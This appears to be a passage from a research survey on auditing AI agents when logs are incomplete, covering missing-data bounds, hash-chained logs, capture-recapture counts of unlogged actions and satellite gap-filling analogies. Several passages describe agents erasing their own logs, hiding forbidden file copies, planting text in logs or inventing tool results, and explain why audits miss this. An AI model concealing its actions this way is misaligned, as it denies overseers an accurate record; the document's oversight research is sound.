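An analyst who assumes MAR would get a different rate from the same records. If loss depends on the alert and not on the verdict, then 72% of the 150 lost sessions with an alert contain a violation, the same share as among the surviving sessions with an alert. That gives 108 violations, plus about 2 among those without an alert, for an overall rate of 1.9%. The company's limit lies between the two estimates, and both assumptions fit the records exactly, so the company has to know how the transcripts were lost to choose between them. An agent that erases its log whenever it has broken a rule fits the first assumption, while software that moves sessions with an alert to a faulty server fits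 the second.

Chen and colleagues use language models to produce such measurements. In their main example, a customer talks to a support system and may or may not leave a rating. The dialogue is available either way, so a model can answer a question about every dialogue, such as whether the problem was solved. The answers need not be accurate, or even unbiased. Classical methods also require a shadow variable informative enough to give a single estimate. Chen and colleagues drop that requirement, call the result a weak shadow variable, and accept a range. For each possible answer, they write an equation like the two above, then find the lowest and highest average ratings that satisfy all the equations.

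They tested this on 3,300 customer-service dialogues from the Chinese retailer JD.com that annotators had rated from 1 to 5. The range for the average rating was 0.23 points wide on average, compared with 2.05 points for worst-case bounds. The midpoint was off by only 0.06 points on average, even though the models' answers correlated with the ratings at just 0.29 to 0.39.

Plain factual questions from the viewpoint of a service auditor worked better than asking the model to imagine the particular customer. Imagining the customer could help the model predict the rating better, but it also made the answer more likely to reflect how willing that customer was to leave a rating, which breaks the second condition.

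These results are promising but come from a partly artificial test. All the ratings were known, and language models simulating the customers determined which ones to treat as missing. Real customers may stay silent for reasons that also affect what a model infers from the dialogue. No one can test the second condition on ratings that are actually missing, so Chen and colleagues add a setting for how far the condition may be violated and widen the range accordingly.

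In AI oversight, the method works better for missing human labels than for missing transcripts. If users report only some of an agent's failures, a model judge can still read every session. If transcripts are lost, only a separate record, such as the alert log, can help. The method also fails if reviewers check only the transcripts the judge flags, because the judge's answer then directly determines which human labels are missing.

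### Recovering some of what was lost

All these methods replace missing data with assumptions. The alternative is to collect some of the missing data. Hansen and Hurwitz proposed doing this for surveys in 1946, by drawing a random sample of the people who did not respond and trying harder to get their answers. *Non-response follow-up for business surveys* describes their paper as one of the first to discuss non-response.

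Suppose the company can restore lost transcripts from a backup, at some expense. It picks 200 of the 2,000 at random, and reviewers find violations in 12 of them, or 6%. That implies about 120 violations among all the lost sessions, so the overall estimate is

$$0.8\times1.0\%+0.2\times6.0\%=2.0\%$$

The 95% interval runs from about 1.3% to 2.7%. Reading a tenth of the lost transcripts has narrowed the range from 20 percentage points to 1.4, without any assumption about why the transcripts were lost.

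The sample also tests the disk-failure explanation, which no analysis of the surviving records could do. If the lost sessions had the same 1% violation rate as the others, 200 of them would contain about 2 violations, and the chance of finding 12 or more would be roughly one in a million. The disk-failure explanation is therefore almost certainly wrong. An engineer can now look for what violating sessions and lost sessions have in common, such as length or a deleted directory.

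The estimate equals the company's limit, so the company still does not know whether to withdraw the agent. More transcripts would help. If the true rate were 2.4%, the company would need about 520 recovered transcripts for a typical interval to exclude 2%.

The sample has to be random, and nearly all of it has to be recoverable. If the backup holds only 150 of the 200 chosen transcripts, and 9 of those 150 contain violations, worst-case bounds apply again to the other 50. The overall violation rate could then be anywhere from 1.7% to 6.7%, even before allowing for sampling error. Replacing those 50 with transcripts that are easier to restore would only hide this problem.

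Survey researchers have shown that a high recovery rate is possible. *A Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response* describes a mail survey in two states, where only 27% and 39% of people replied. The researchers randomly selected 1,300 non-respondents, offered them money and a shorter questionnaire, and got answers from more than 90%. Random follow-up can also save money. In *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys*, Mather, Boulet and Brennan (2024) describe how the Canadian Social Survey telephoned only a random subset of the non-respondents.

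### When a component fails during a live decision

A monitor that has to give an immediate verdict cannot wait for follow-up, so its designers must decide in advance how to treat a failed component. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines five scores from three detectors of AI-generated images. In an early version, a detector that could not read an image returned 0, which in this system means "certainly real". When all five scores are 0, the system gives a 0.06% chance that the image is AI-generated, so anyone able to make the detectors fail could have had an AI-generated image rated almost certainly real.

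They then replaced the zeros with an explicit marker for a missing score, which led to the opposite error. The model that combined the scores had never learned to handle this marker, so its output was arbitrary. When five scores were missing, it put the chance that the image was AI-generated at 99.95%.

In the finished system, this reversed two verdicts. On a one-pixel image, four scores were missing and the one working detector gave a 1.9% chance of AI generation, but the system reported 99.85%. On an image of 4,096 by 3 pixels, the two remaining scores were 28% and 22%, but the system reported 99.91%. It did warn that some detectors had failed.

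Deleting scores at random would have exposed the problem less clearly. The real failures depended on the image, and three of the five scores failed together because they share a preprocessing step. These failures may be rare in ordinary use, since none occurred in 2,080 normal images and the two reversed verdicts came from 14 inputs that Singh and colleagues designed to cause problems.

A simple rule outside the model prevented both errors. The system gives a verdict only if at least two detectors of different design have returned scores, and it then averages the available scores. Under this rule, the one-pixel image gets no verdict and the other gets a 25% chance of AI generation, in line with the detectors that worked.

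### Whether wide bounds are of any use

Few managers would know how to act on a violation rate of "0.8% to 20.8%". The upper figure assumes that every lost session contained a violation, which nobody believes. Van Buuren objects similarly to assuming that everyone who left a clinical study died, which can change the result substantially but is too improbable to matter. He notes that the US National Research Council wants sensitivity analysis in the main report of every trial, but he would use it only when there are plausible scenarios to test. Otherwise, he prefers a carefully built imputation model.

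The bounds are wide because the records are incomplete. Any narrower range depends on an assumption about the lost sessions, which readers can't judge unless it is stated. Bounds can also reveal mistakes. In the Slovenian survey they ran from 69.4% to 90.4%, while using only complete responses gave 92.8%. That figure was impossible given the survey's answers, because it left out people who said no to one question and "don't know" to the other, and a single no ruled out a yes vote.

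Van Buuren's objection is strongest where people have long experience with the gaps. Doctors know a good deal about why patients leave trials and can say which scenarios are realistic. Nobody has comparable experience with agents that may erase their own records, so a company has less reason to dismiss a high value of $k$. It would still be a mistake to use 20.8% as an estimate, as a rule that counted every gap as a violation would do. The bounds are more useful alongside the tipping point, $k=6$, where the decision changes. To find out whether $k$ is that high, the manager would need to recover a few hundred transcripts.

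The company can use the same arithmetic to set a logging standard in advance. With 80 violations on record in 10,000 sessions, the company could lose up to 120 transcripts and still be certain that the agent was within its 2% limit.

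## Estimating and auditing actions that no log recorded

In the session example, the company can work out bounds and a tipping point only because a separate counter shows that 2,000 transcripts are missing. Many logs have no such counter. If an agent sends an email and nothing records it, the log looks the same as if the agent had never sent it, so there is no visible gap for a person or a model to fill.

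### Why a verified log can be incomplete

A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries, and it is complete if every event has an entry. The usual security tools for logs protect only integrity. A common one is the hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the data behind it change. Each entry $e_i$ gets a hash that also covers the previous hash:

$$h_i=H(h_{i-1}\,\|\,e_i)$$

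In a hash-chained log, if someone edits an entry, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. A digital signature also shows who sealed the entries. But if the software never writes an entry for an action, the chain links the entries on either side, and every link is valid. Deleting the newest entries also leaves a valid chain, though an outsider who kept a hash from one of the deleted entries could detect the deletion.

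*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that regularly publishes its hashes on a public blockchain, where the operator can't change them. In the paper's tests, the recorder detected every edit, deletion and reordering of recorded events. The design explicitly doesn't aim for completeness, because the recorder can protect only the events that reach it.

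Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that allows or refuses an agent's tool calls and stores each decision in a hash chain. In one setup, the database confirmed each write before saving it to disk. When Shaw crashed the database in five runs, 7 decisions that clients had already received disappeared, at least one per run, yet every chain still passed verification. When the service instead saved each decision to disk before answering, every decision that reached a client was in the chain across 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault. This slowed the service, and one customer's chain handled a median of only 58.5 decisions per second on the test laptop.

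Even this chain records decisions, which can differ from what the agent did. In the same runs, 4,548 decisions arrived after the two-second deadline. A client set to refuse unanswered calls would already have refused those calls, so the chain can record permission for a call that never ran. Other clients may proceed without an answer, and they write a "gap marker" to their own journals to show later readers that a decision is missing. Shaw also assumes that every tool call goes through the service. A call that bypasses it leaves neither an entry nor a marker.

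### Comparing a log with an outside record

Sometimes the program that writes the log leaves things out. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) modified a harness, the software that runs an agent and writes its log, to falsify the hash-chained log in 28 runs. The harness left out a reply from the model in half of the runs and added a sentence the model had never written in the other half, but the hash chain still verified in all 28.

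Unmodified harnesses leave gaps in their logs too. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or a similar one, the logs of 19 of 28 runs lacked tool calls that the model had made. SWE-agent did not carry out the rejected calls, but an auditor checking the logs for attempted violations would miss them.

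Careful reading did not reveal such omissions. Dai and colleagues asked two models whether each log was faithful. One model rejected 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest logs. The other rejected 8 of the 14 logs with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest logs.

Comparing the log with an outside record worked much better. A separate program recorded all traffic between the harness and the model, along with every process the harness started. A mechanical check of the log against this record, and of the record against the log, found 64 of 66 planted changes and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps such a record.

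A simpler safeguard is to number the entries. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording multi-agent systems, numbers each channel's entries separately, so if entries 41, 42 and 44 survive, an auditor knows that 43 is missing. This works only on channels that pass through a recorder, and if the last few entries are lost, the surviving numbers show no gap.

### Counting what nobody recorded

When several programs act without a shared counter, an auditor can use capture-recapture to estimate how many actions no log recorded. The method, which biologists use to count animals, needs at least two incomplete records of the same events.

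Suppose an agent's telemetry, the stream of records its software sends out as it works, holds 80 actions. The end state, meaning the files, database rows and sent messages that remain after the run, shows 60. Matching the two finds 48 actions in both:

| | In the end state | Not in the end state |
|---|---|---|
| In telemetry | 48 | 32 |
| Not in telemetry | 12 | unknown |

Telemetry holds 48 of the 60 actions visible in the end state, or 80%. If it also holds 80% of the actions that the end state does not show, then the 32 are 80% of 40, and 8 are missing from both. As a formula,

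$$\text{unseen}=\frac{\text{telemetry only}\times\text{end state only}}{\text{both}}=\frac{32\times12}{48}=8$$

The two records together contain 92 different actions out of an estimated 100. A standard formula gives a 95% interval of about 92 to 108 for the total, so anywhere from 0 to 16 unseen actions is plausible.

The interval does not account for the possibility that the assumption is wrong. Suppose the agent took 120 actions, and telemetry caught 80% of those visible in the end state but only 53% of the others. The table would contain the same three numbers, although 28 actions would be missing from both records. This could happen if telemetry tended to lose temporary files that the agent later deleted. As with MAR and MNAR, we cannot tell from the records alone which history is true.

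### A test with real losses

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested the method on a rig whose logs actually lose records. Two programs replayed recorded agent sessions without a shared counter. Three records covered their actions: the programs' own telemetry, access logs from the receiving end, and the end state with outgoing messages. In the main condition, a script shut down the telemetry and access-log relays for 15 to 45 seconds. A separate ledger kept the true count of actions. Each run had 316 to 353 actions, and on average 6.8% of them were in none of the three records.

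Theodoro chose the estimator in advance. It merges the two telemetry logs into one list and applies the formula above, with an interval that widens when the pattern of losses varies between sessions. The table shows the results for 277 runs:

| Method | Runs whose interval held the true count | Median error, in actions |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry and end state | 269 | 3.9 |
| The same records with a simpler textbook interval | 250 | 4.0 |
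| Gaps in the sequence numbers | 34 | 14.3 |
| Every action found in any record | 2 | 22.0 |
| The two telemetry logs alone | 10 | 50.7 |

Without the end state, the method did worse than counting the known actions. The same outage hit both telemetry logs, so they mostly lost the same actions, and their overlap gave little information about the actions missing from both. The comparison with sequence numbers is less informative because that method did not use the end state.

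Of the 300 planned runs, 23 failed checks on timing and equipment, mostly around when the laptop slept or ran low on battery. Counting those 23 as failures gives 269 of 300, or 89.7%, with an interval of 85.7% to 92.6%. The target was a lower bound of at least 90%, so the result is inconclusive by this calculation. Theodoro later scored the 20 excluded runs that had left a full record, and the estimate's interval contained the true count in 19 of them. The exclusions therefore probably did not make the method look better than it is.

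The study has a single author and used only one rig. Each run drew 24 sessions from a pool of 72, so the runs were not independent, and each lasted only about two minutes. No agent in the live test altered or deleted a record on purpose.

### Failures that the estimate does not reveal

Four earlier studies by Theodoro used complete logs from live agents and simulated the loss of records. In many cases, the method failed and nothing in the result showed it. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals with and without each fault. The last two rows come from analyses outside the registered plan.

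| Fault | Coverage with the fault | Coverage without it |
|---|---|---|
| Records matched by what the action did, office tasks | 89.3% | 94.8% |
| The same, infrastructure tasks | 40.1% | 94.6% |
| Actions run through a batch tool that no log itemised | 75.9% | 94.9% |
| A log lost all the lines of a script together | 46.9% | 95.2% |
| Logs lost a fifth more of the actions hidden from the end state | 18.7% | 95.2% |
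| Logs lost actions in blocks of 12 | 55.9% | 95.2% |

Matching records by an action's effect can fail when an agent does the same thing twice. If an agent makes two identical database updates, and telemetry records only the second while the end state shows only the first, the matching program may treat them as the same update and count an overlap that does not exist.

The fifth row is the most worrying for oversight. Losing only a fifth more of the hidden actions made the interval unreliable but barely widened it. When four fifths more were lost, coverage recovered to 90.7%, but only because the average interval had widened to about 1,900 actions.

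From these results Theodoro derives six conditions for relying on the count:

1. No trusted counter numbers every action. If there is one, the auditor should read it instead.
2. Exact identifiers that the model cannot change link the records of each action.
3. At least two logs list every action separately, whatever route it takes, and no log loses a batch as a unit.
4. One record is of a different kind from the others, as the end state is from telemetry.
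5. The end state shows the actions that all the logs lost as often as it shows the rest.
6. The interval allows for losses in blocks.

An auditor has to check these in the system's design, because the estimate does not show when one of them fails. The fifth is the hardest to establish. In the live test, the end state showed 59.6% of the actions that both telemetry logs had lost and 60.4% of the others. These rates are close, but the sessions started at different times, so each outage hit some near their beginning and others near their end. The end state showed 44% of the actions from the first fifth of a session and 81% from the last fifth, because later work often overwrote earlier work. If all sessions started together and an outage made both logs lose the first fifth of each, the estimate would be too low by about 0.3 actions for every action lost.

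An agent that hides its actions would violate the fifth condition more directly. If it makes a forbidden copy of a file, deletes the copy and then erases the log entries, the action is missing from both records. The method would then undercount the actions an overseer most wants to find.

### Models that reconstruct missing entries

An estimate that 8 actions went unlogged doesn't show what they were or whether any broke a rule. Security teams have more experience with reconstructing missing log entries. After an alert, an analyst traces the attack backwards through records of programs, files and network connections to find out how the attacker got in, and missing entries interrupt the trace.

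*SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at a large internet company that uses a language model to infer links missing from the logs. In one case, a Python program had contacted a malicious address, but no log entry linked the program to the script it had run. The model inferred from the text of the commands that the script was a renamed text file, then traced that file to a downloaded archive.

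The model fills in templates for database queries, selects up to three relevant results and adds them to a tree of events. If a query finds nothing useful, the model widens the search, for example from a file to the folder that held it. When no entry connects a new event to the tree, the system adds a link labelled "potential correlation" so that an analyst can tell it from a recorded link. The system then rechecks the tree and removes links that look irrelevant.

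Li and colleagues tested the system on 125 cases with missing log data. It bridged the gap in 93.9% of cases where a link between two events was missing, 88.9% where a detail of an event was missing, and 78.3% where a whole file, program or address was missing. These rates describe whole investigations, so they do not measure how likely any single inferred link is to be right. Three security analysts helped decide the correct answers, so those answers were also partly expert reconstructions.

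Another test used 25 cases that nobody could solve from the surviving logs, so the correct answer was that the attacker's entry point could not be determined. The company's earlier tool, which gave its language model little guidance, still reported an entry point in 22, 18 and 17 of them over three runs, while SherAgent did so in 3, 2 and 2. The comparison is biased towards SherAgent, because Li and colleagues picked cases where the earlier tool had invented an answer. Even with that advantage, SherAgent invented an entry point about one time in ten.

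Three runs of SherAgent on the same case gave identical results 88.5% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the earlier tool, though identical results can still be wrong. In live use, staff checked 980 results and judged more than 96% successful, but they were reading the system's own reports and may have accepted some plausible mistakes. Most of the errors Li and colleagues analysed (61.8%) occurred because the company had already deleted the older logs, and they classed only 3.6% as hallucinated judgements. An attacker could also plant misleading text in a command for the model to read, and an agent could plant such text in its own logs.

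Nian and colleagues describe a different kind of recovery, which requires the operator to embed a hidden statistical signal in each agent's text beforehand. If the logs later disappear, an auditor with the key can work out which agent wrote which part of a shared document. In tests with four to six agents, the method correctly attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words). It cannot recover an approval or a tool call that left no text, so Nian and colleagues do not count it as support for checking policies.

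### Verdicts when records are missing

An auditor usually has to judge a claim about many actions, such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, extend the three verdicts for single actions to claims of this kind. Before anyone reads a record, the claim must name the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records required and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The auditor then reaches one of three verdicts:

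- Contradicted: the records establish that at least one action violated the policy.
- Supported: the evidence shows that the records captured every relevant action, and each one complied.
- Undecidable: neither of these holds, and the auditor names the missing record.

Their invented case concerns a firm whose agent emails documents. They narrow the firm's claim to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March. For each one, a signed-in person must have already approved a permission that names the recipient and the exact file. The evidence comes from the logs of the agent, the permission server and a mail gateway that every external email passes through.

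| Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | Claim undecidable |
| All three logs agree on one email and its approval | That email complied |
| Someone clicked "confirm" in the chat, but the complete server log holds no permission | Claim contradicted |
| The server's log for that hour is lost | That email undecidable |
| The signed agent log lists three emails, but the gateway shows four from the same account | Fourth email undecidable |

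In the last row, either the agent or a person using the shared account may have sent the fourth email. The agent's log passes its signature check either way.

A single proven violation contradicts the claim that every email was approved, however many other records are missing, but supporting the claim requires evidence about every email. Zhao and colleagues prove this by comparing two histories. In both, the agent's log is the only record, and every email in it has an approval. The second history also includes one unapproved email that the agent did not log. This email makes the claim false, but the auditor reads the same records in both histories, so a rule that never errs cannot return "supported" in either.

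The proof assumes that an agent may omit actions but never records one it did not take. This assumption is doubtful for agents that invent tool results, so a contradiction is more reliable evidence when an outside record also shows the action. The case is a teaching example, and Zhao and colleagues have not tested the method on real audits.

### Where a filled entry could enter a verdict

Suppose a model reconstructs the lost hour of the permission server's log. Because the same employee approved most similar emails, the model fills in an approval for this one, and the auditor marks the email as compliant. A more conservative model might leave the approval out, and an auditor who took the reconstructed log to be complete would record a violation. Both verdicts would rest on a model's guess, and it would still be impossible to tell which was correct.

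Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that a reconstruction from partial records should include every action those records leave possible, and should narrow as more records turn up. For example, if the agent's credentials allowed emails but not payments during an hour with no logs, an auditor can rule out payments made with those credentials but can't rule out any particular email. Tallam also requires the record to distinguish "this record is missing" from "no action occurred here". A model that returns only the most likely sequence of events leaves out the other possible actions and doesn't make this distinction.

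An estimated count adds little when the claim is about every action. In the capture-recapture example, the 12 actions that appear only in the end state already contradict the claim that telemetry holds every action, and nobody can identify any of the 8 estimated actions. An estimate of zero would not support the claim either. If telemetry held all 60 actions in the end state, the formula would give zero unseen actions, but the agent could still have taken an action that left no trace in either record.

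Estimates are more useful for claims about rates, such as the claim that the agent is within the company's 2% limit. With 2,000 transcripts missing, that claim is undecidable because the worst-case bounds lie on both sides of the limit. A random sample of recovered transcripts could settle it if the company had agreed in advance to accept a 95% interval as evidence. Zhao and colleagues do not address sampling, so this would add to their method.

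An auditor could use a capture-recapture estimate in the same way, but only if its assumption is stated too. Suppose a vendor claims that its telemetry captures at least 70% of an agent's actions. If telemetry recorded 80 actions and the estimate's upper limit is 108 in total, the share is at least 74%, which seems to support the claim. But the same records are also consistent with 120 actions, of which telemetry captured only 67%. The auditor could at most report that the claim holds if telemetry is as likely to lose actions visible in the end state as hidden ones. The auditor could reject a claim of 90% without that assumption, because telemetry captured only 80 of the 92 known actions, so its share is at most 87%.

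A reconstructed entry can also help an auditor decide where to look. If a model infers that someone probably approved the email, the auditor can search the server's backups for a signed permission that matches the email's recipient and file. If the auditor finds one, they can enter it in the verdict as an observed record and no longer need the model's guess.

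## Satellite records: how gaps are filled, checked and used

An auditor who finds a signed permission in a backup can replace a guess with a measurement. Earth scientists also look for second records, but often none exists, so they have spent decades filling gaps in satellite images and other instrument records. In some cases, a better instrument later showed which filled values were wrong and why. Several of those mistakes could easily recur in AI oversight.

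### Why images have gaps

Thick cloud blocks the visible light and heat that many satellites measure. Satellites in low orbit also pass over any one place only at certain times, so they miss short events between passes. Sensors also break. In May 2003, Landsat 7, a US satellite that photographs land, lost the mirror mechanism that compensated for its forward motion. Rulloni, Bustos and Flesia (2018), in *Large gaps imputation in remote sensed imagery of the environment*, report that about 22% of each later image is missing, in strips up to 14 pixels wide.

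The broken mechanism removes strips at fixed positions in the image, regardless of what is on the ground. By the definitions used here, these gaps resemble the disk failure in the session example, although Rulloni and colleagues call them non-ignorable. Cloud is a harder case because the weather that hides the ground also changes it.

### Ways to fill a missing pixel

The simplest method is interpolation in time, which takes a value between the last clear image and the next one. It works well for slow changes such as leaf growth, but it misses a flood that begins and ends under cloud.

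Kriging uses space instead, filling a pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The weights depend on how quickly similarity falls with distance. Kriging also gives each filled pixel an error estimate, which grows with the distance to real data. Rulloni and colleagues warn that in large gaps, programs of this kind start at the edge and use their own filled values as neighbours further in, so errors build up towards the centre.

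DINEOF (Data Interpolating Empirical Orthogonal Functions) fills gaps using both time and space. It arranges the images as a table with a row for each pixel and a column for each date, and puts an average in every gap. It then finds the few patterns that best reproduce the table, replaces the values in the gaps with values calculated from those patterns, and repeats both steps until the values barely change. BenchPress uses the same method, low-rank matrix completion, for benchmark scores, with models and benchmarks in place of pixels and dates.

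Analysts can also fill gaps with data from another image. The US Geological Survey and NASA filled the missing strips in Landsat 7 images with pieces of older images, adjusted to match the brightness around each gap. An Australian government report found that the filled images were similar in quality to undamaged ones but masked changes in the environment. For example, a forest cleared since the older image was taken would still appear in the filled strip. Sensor fusion avoids this by using images from a different satellite that photographed the same place at about the same time, usually in less detail.

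Learned models, such as neural networks and boosted decision trees, can combine all these sources. In boosted trees, each small tree corrects the errors of the trees before it.

### A regression fill, step by step

The method that worked best for Rulloni and colleagues is a simple form of fusion. It needs the damaged image and a coarser image from the same time. In their tests, each coarse pixel covered a block of 5 by 5 fine pixels. The method works as follows:

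1. Lay the coarse image over the damaged one, so that every block of 25 fine pixels has one coarse value.
2. Set aside the blocks that have no missing pixels.
3. Choose a position within the block, such as the top left corner. Across the complete blocks, fit a straight line that predicts the fine pixel in that position from the coarse value.
4. Use the line to fill that position in every damaged block where it is missing.
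5. Repeat for the other 24 positions and for each colour band.

Suppose brightness is measured from 0 to 255, and the line for the top left corner has a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of 12. If the coarse pixel over a damaged block has brightness 100, the method fills the corner with 0.9 × 100 + 12 = 102.

Real pixels scatter around the line. The statistical model includes a random error for this scatter, but the fill leaves it out, so the filled strips are smoother than the ground they represent. A count of unusually bright pixels in the strips would be too low. Similarly, filling each lost session with its most likely verdict removes the violations.

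### The temperature under a cloud

Satellites can measure the temperature of the ground from the heat it radiates. Cloud blocks that heat, so the record contains temperatures only for clear skies. By day, cloud also shades the ground and cools it.

In an invented example, a satellite passes over a field at midday on 100 summer days. The ground is at 35°C on the 60 clear days and 27°C on the 40 cloudy ones. An analyst fills in each cloudy day using clear days before and after, or clear pixels nearby, and gets 35°C each time. The filled record averages 35°C, but the true average is 31.8°C. The filled values are a fair estimate of how hot the field would have been without cloud, but the ground was actually at 27°C when the satellite passed over on those days.

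At night the error reverses, because cloud slows the loss of heat. If the ground cools to 15°C on clear nights and 18°C on cloudy ones, the filled values are 3°C too cold. The filled record then shows a 20°C swing between day and night all summer, although the swing on cloudy days was only 9°C. Averaging day and night makes the error look smaller, because the +8°C daytime error and the −3°C night-time error partly cancel, leaving +2.5°C.

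A more elaborate model trained on the same record would make the same mistake. The analyst knows which pixels were cloudy, but the record contains no temperatures under cloud for a model to learn from. Those must come from another source, such as weather stations or microwave sensors, which can measure through most cloud but produce coarser images. If stations show that cloudy ground is 8°C cooler than clear ground at midday, the analyst can subtract 8°C from each fill. This correction has the same role as $k$, the factor by which the violation rate in lost sessions differs from the rate in surviving ones.

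### What a test with hidden pixels can show

Analysts usually test a filling method by hiding known pixels, but in the temperature example they can hide only cloud-free pixels. If the method predicts those to within 1°C, analysts may report an error of 1°C when the error on a cloudy day is 8°C.

The shape of the gaps matters too, because a single hidden pixel with known neighbours on every side is much easier to fill than the middle of a large cloud. Rulloni and colleagues therefore cut strips shaped like the real gaps out of 64 undamaged Landsat images, removing 26% of each. Their regression method scored best on all four measures of quality.

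Even this test was easier than real use. The researchers made the coarse images by averaging blocks of the undamaged originals, so the values that guided each fill came partly from the pixels being tested. An image from a real second satellite would have a different calibration and might not line up exactly. They chose this design to keep such errors out of the comparison, and they shifted some coarse images by a few pixels to measure the effect of misalignment. The result is good evidence about which method is best under these conditions, but weaker evidence about how large its errors would be in practice.

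### A bias in carbon records

A mistake in a gap-filling method can go uncorrected for years, even when thousands of people use the method. The clearest case comes from ground-based towers that measure how much carbon dioxide an ecosystem takes up or releases. Scientists use them to check whether forests and peatlands store as much carbon as their owners hope. The towers use a technique called eddy covariance, which gives a reading every half hour, but instruments fail and some weather makes the readings invalid. In FLUXNET2015, a global collection of these records, 68% of the half-hourly values are missing on average.

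The standard way to fill the gaps is marginal distribution sampling, which averages readings from nearby days when sunlight, temperature and air dryness were similar, within set limits. An earlier comparison of 15 filling methods found that the choice of method made only a modest difference to the annual total, but it covered only forests within a 20-degree band of latitude.

Vekuri, Tuovinen and colleagues (2023), in *A widely-used eddy covariance gap-filling method creates systematic bias in carbon balance*, tested the method on 882 years of data from 141 sites. In the far north, it made carbon sources look too large and carbon sinks too small. Northern sites have many dim half-hours and few bright ones, so a sample of "similar" conditions tends to contain more readings from slightly dimmer half-hours than the missing one than from slightly brighter ones. Because plants take up less carbon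 in dimmer light, the filled values tend to underestimate uptake.

In an invented example, a reading is missing at a light level of 300 watts per square metre, where the true uptake is 6.0 units. The method averages 20 readings of 5.4 at 270 watts and 10 readings of 6.6 at 330 watts. The result is 5.8, which is 3% too low. One correction that Vekuri and colleagues propose is to average the darker and brighter readings separately and then take the midpoint, which gives (5.4 + 6.6)/2 = 6.0.

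The 3% error in a single reading has the same sign nearly every time, so these errors add up over a year, whereas random errors would mostly cancel out. To measure the effect on annual totals, researchers created complete artificial records for ten northern sites and removed data in realistic patterns. With 70% of the data missing, the median error at each site was between 3 and 17 grams of carbon per square metre per year, and the largest error in any trial was 42. Northern ecosystems take up about 17 grams on average. A boosted-tree model had median errors between −4 and 2 grams.

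The study used artificial records because the usual test, hiding real readings and checking how well the method fills them in, would have exaggerated the method's net bias. Most real gaps occur at night, but most surviving readings come from the day. The method's error at night is smaller and has the opposite sign, so a test on surviving readings would give too much weight to the daytime error. In the temperature example, the same kind of test hides the bias instead. An overseer who tests a filling method on surviving sessions therefore cannot assume that the test will overstate the bias rather than hide it.

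As with the survey imputations, accuracy on individual values was a poor guide to error in the total. Narrowing the limits for "similar" light reduced the error in the annual total but increased the typical error of individual fills, because each average then used fewer readings. Averaging the darker and brighter readings separately reduced the annual error without making individual fills less accurate, though some annual error remained.

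The correction is now available to users, at least as an option. Version 1.3.3 of REddyProc, a free program for processing these data, added an "experimental version" of it in January 2024, according to the release notes (EarthyScience, 2025). FLUXNET's own processing software now has better weather data for filling gaps and handles long gaps more flexibly, according to AmeriFlux's *Announcing the FLUXNET Shuttle*. Users of northern data still have to find out which variant filled the gaps in a particular file.

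### How data products mark filled values

Satellite agencies publish their data at numbered processing levels. Level 1 holds calibrated sensor readings, and level 2 holds quantities derived from them, such as temperature. Level 3 has these quantities on a regular grid, usually with the gaps left blank. Level 4 contains the output of models or combined analyses, usually with the gaps filled. A user who wants only measurements can go back to an earlier level if the agency has kept it.

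A data file can include a second column that marks each value as measured or filled. In FLUXNET data, every carbon reading has a quality flag, and zero means the tower measured the value. Vekuri and colleagues relied on this flag. Without it, they would have compared the method's fills partly with its own earlier fills, and the bias would have been much harder to find.

A flag can record more than whether a value was measured or filled. The processing notes *u\* filtering* describe a program that stores six fields for each gap it fills: the filled value, the number of readings averaged, their standard deviation, a code for the method, the number of days searched, and a quality class that gets worse as the search widens. The program does not use filled values as neighbours, so no fill depends on another. A record of agent sessions could easily hold the same fields, with the judge model's version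 and prompt in place of the method code.

The version of the whole file also matters. Since December 2025, AmeriFlux, the network for the Americas, has put a "v" before the version number in the names of newly processed files to distinguish them from older ones.

Flags are useful only if people act on them. *Evaluating modeling approaches for estimating net ecosystem exchange in Canadian peatlands* describes a study of 21 sites that were missing between 15% and 77% of their half-hourly data. The researchers filled the gaps by the standard method and used the completed records to train and test new models. They argue that too little data would have remained otherwise, and that the filled records reflect what a site would report under standard practice. This is reasonable for training, but a test against filled values partly measures agreement with the filling method, so a new model that copied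 the method's bias would score well. Developers have the same problem when they test a new judge on labels that an older judge filled in.

### Errors that do not average out

To work out how uncertain a total is, a user needs to know how the errors in the filled values are related, as well as how large each is likely to be. Suppose each of the 48 half-hourly values in a day has a standard error of 1 unit. The standard error of the daily total is $\sqrt{48}$, or about 7 units, if the errors are independent and partly cancel, but 48 units if every value is wrong by the same amount in the same direction. The REddyProc release that added the northern correction also changed its plots of daily sums from assuming independent errors to assuming identical ones, described in the release notes as the conservative choice.

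*Improved uncertainty estimates for eddy covariance-based carbon dioxide balances using deep ensembles* (Vekuri, Tuovinen and colleagues, 2025) tested several gap-filling methods on artificial records for European forests. Tree-based models gave accurate error estimates for short periods but not for long-term totals. The standard method's stated uncertainty was clearly too small for long gaps. One long gap, in a dry, warm period with few similar measurements, produced an uncertainty of up to 99 grams, while most gaps of up to a month produced less than 50. Groups of neural networks gave better error estimates, except when a long gap coincided with rapid change in the ecosystem.

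That exception is relevant to AI logs. If an outage begins on the day a company updates its agent, the surviving transcripts come from the old version, and the spread between the values that several models fill in may not show that the new version behaves differently.

### When the observed party makes the gap

Many ships broadcast their position through a transponder, and satellites collect the signals, but a crew can switch the transponder off. If a ship disappears near a protected fishing ground and reappears two days later on the far side, interpolation draws a straight line between the two points, as if the ship had simply sailed across. A model trained on ships that kept their transponders on would probably fill the gap in a similar way, because most of its examples come from crews with no reason to hide their movements.

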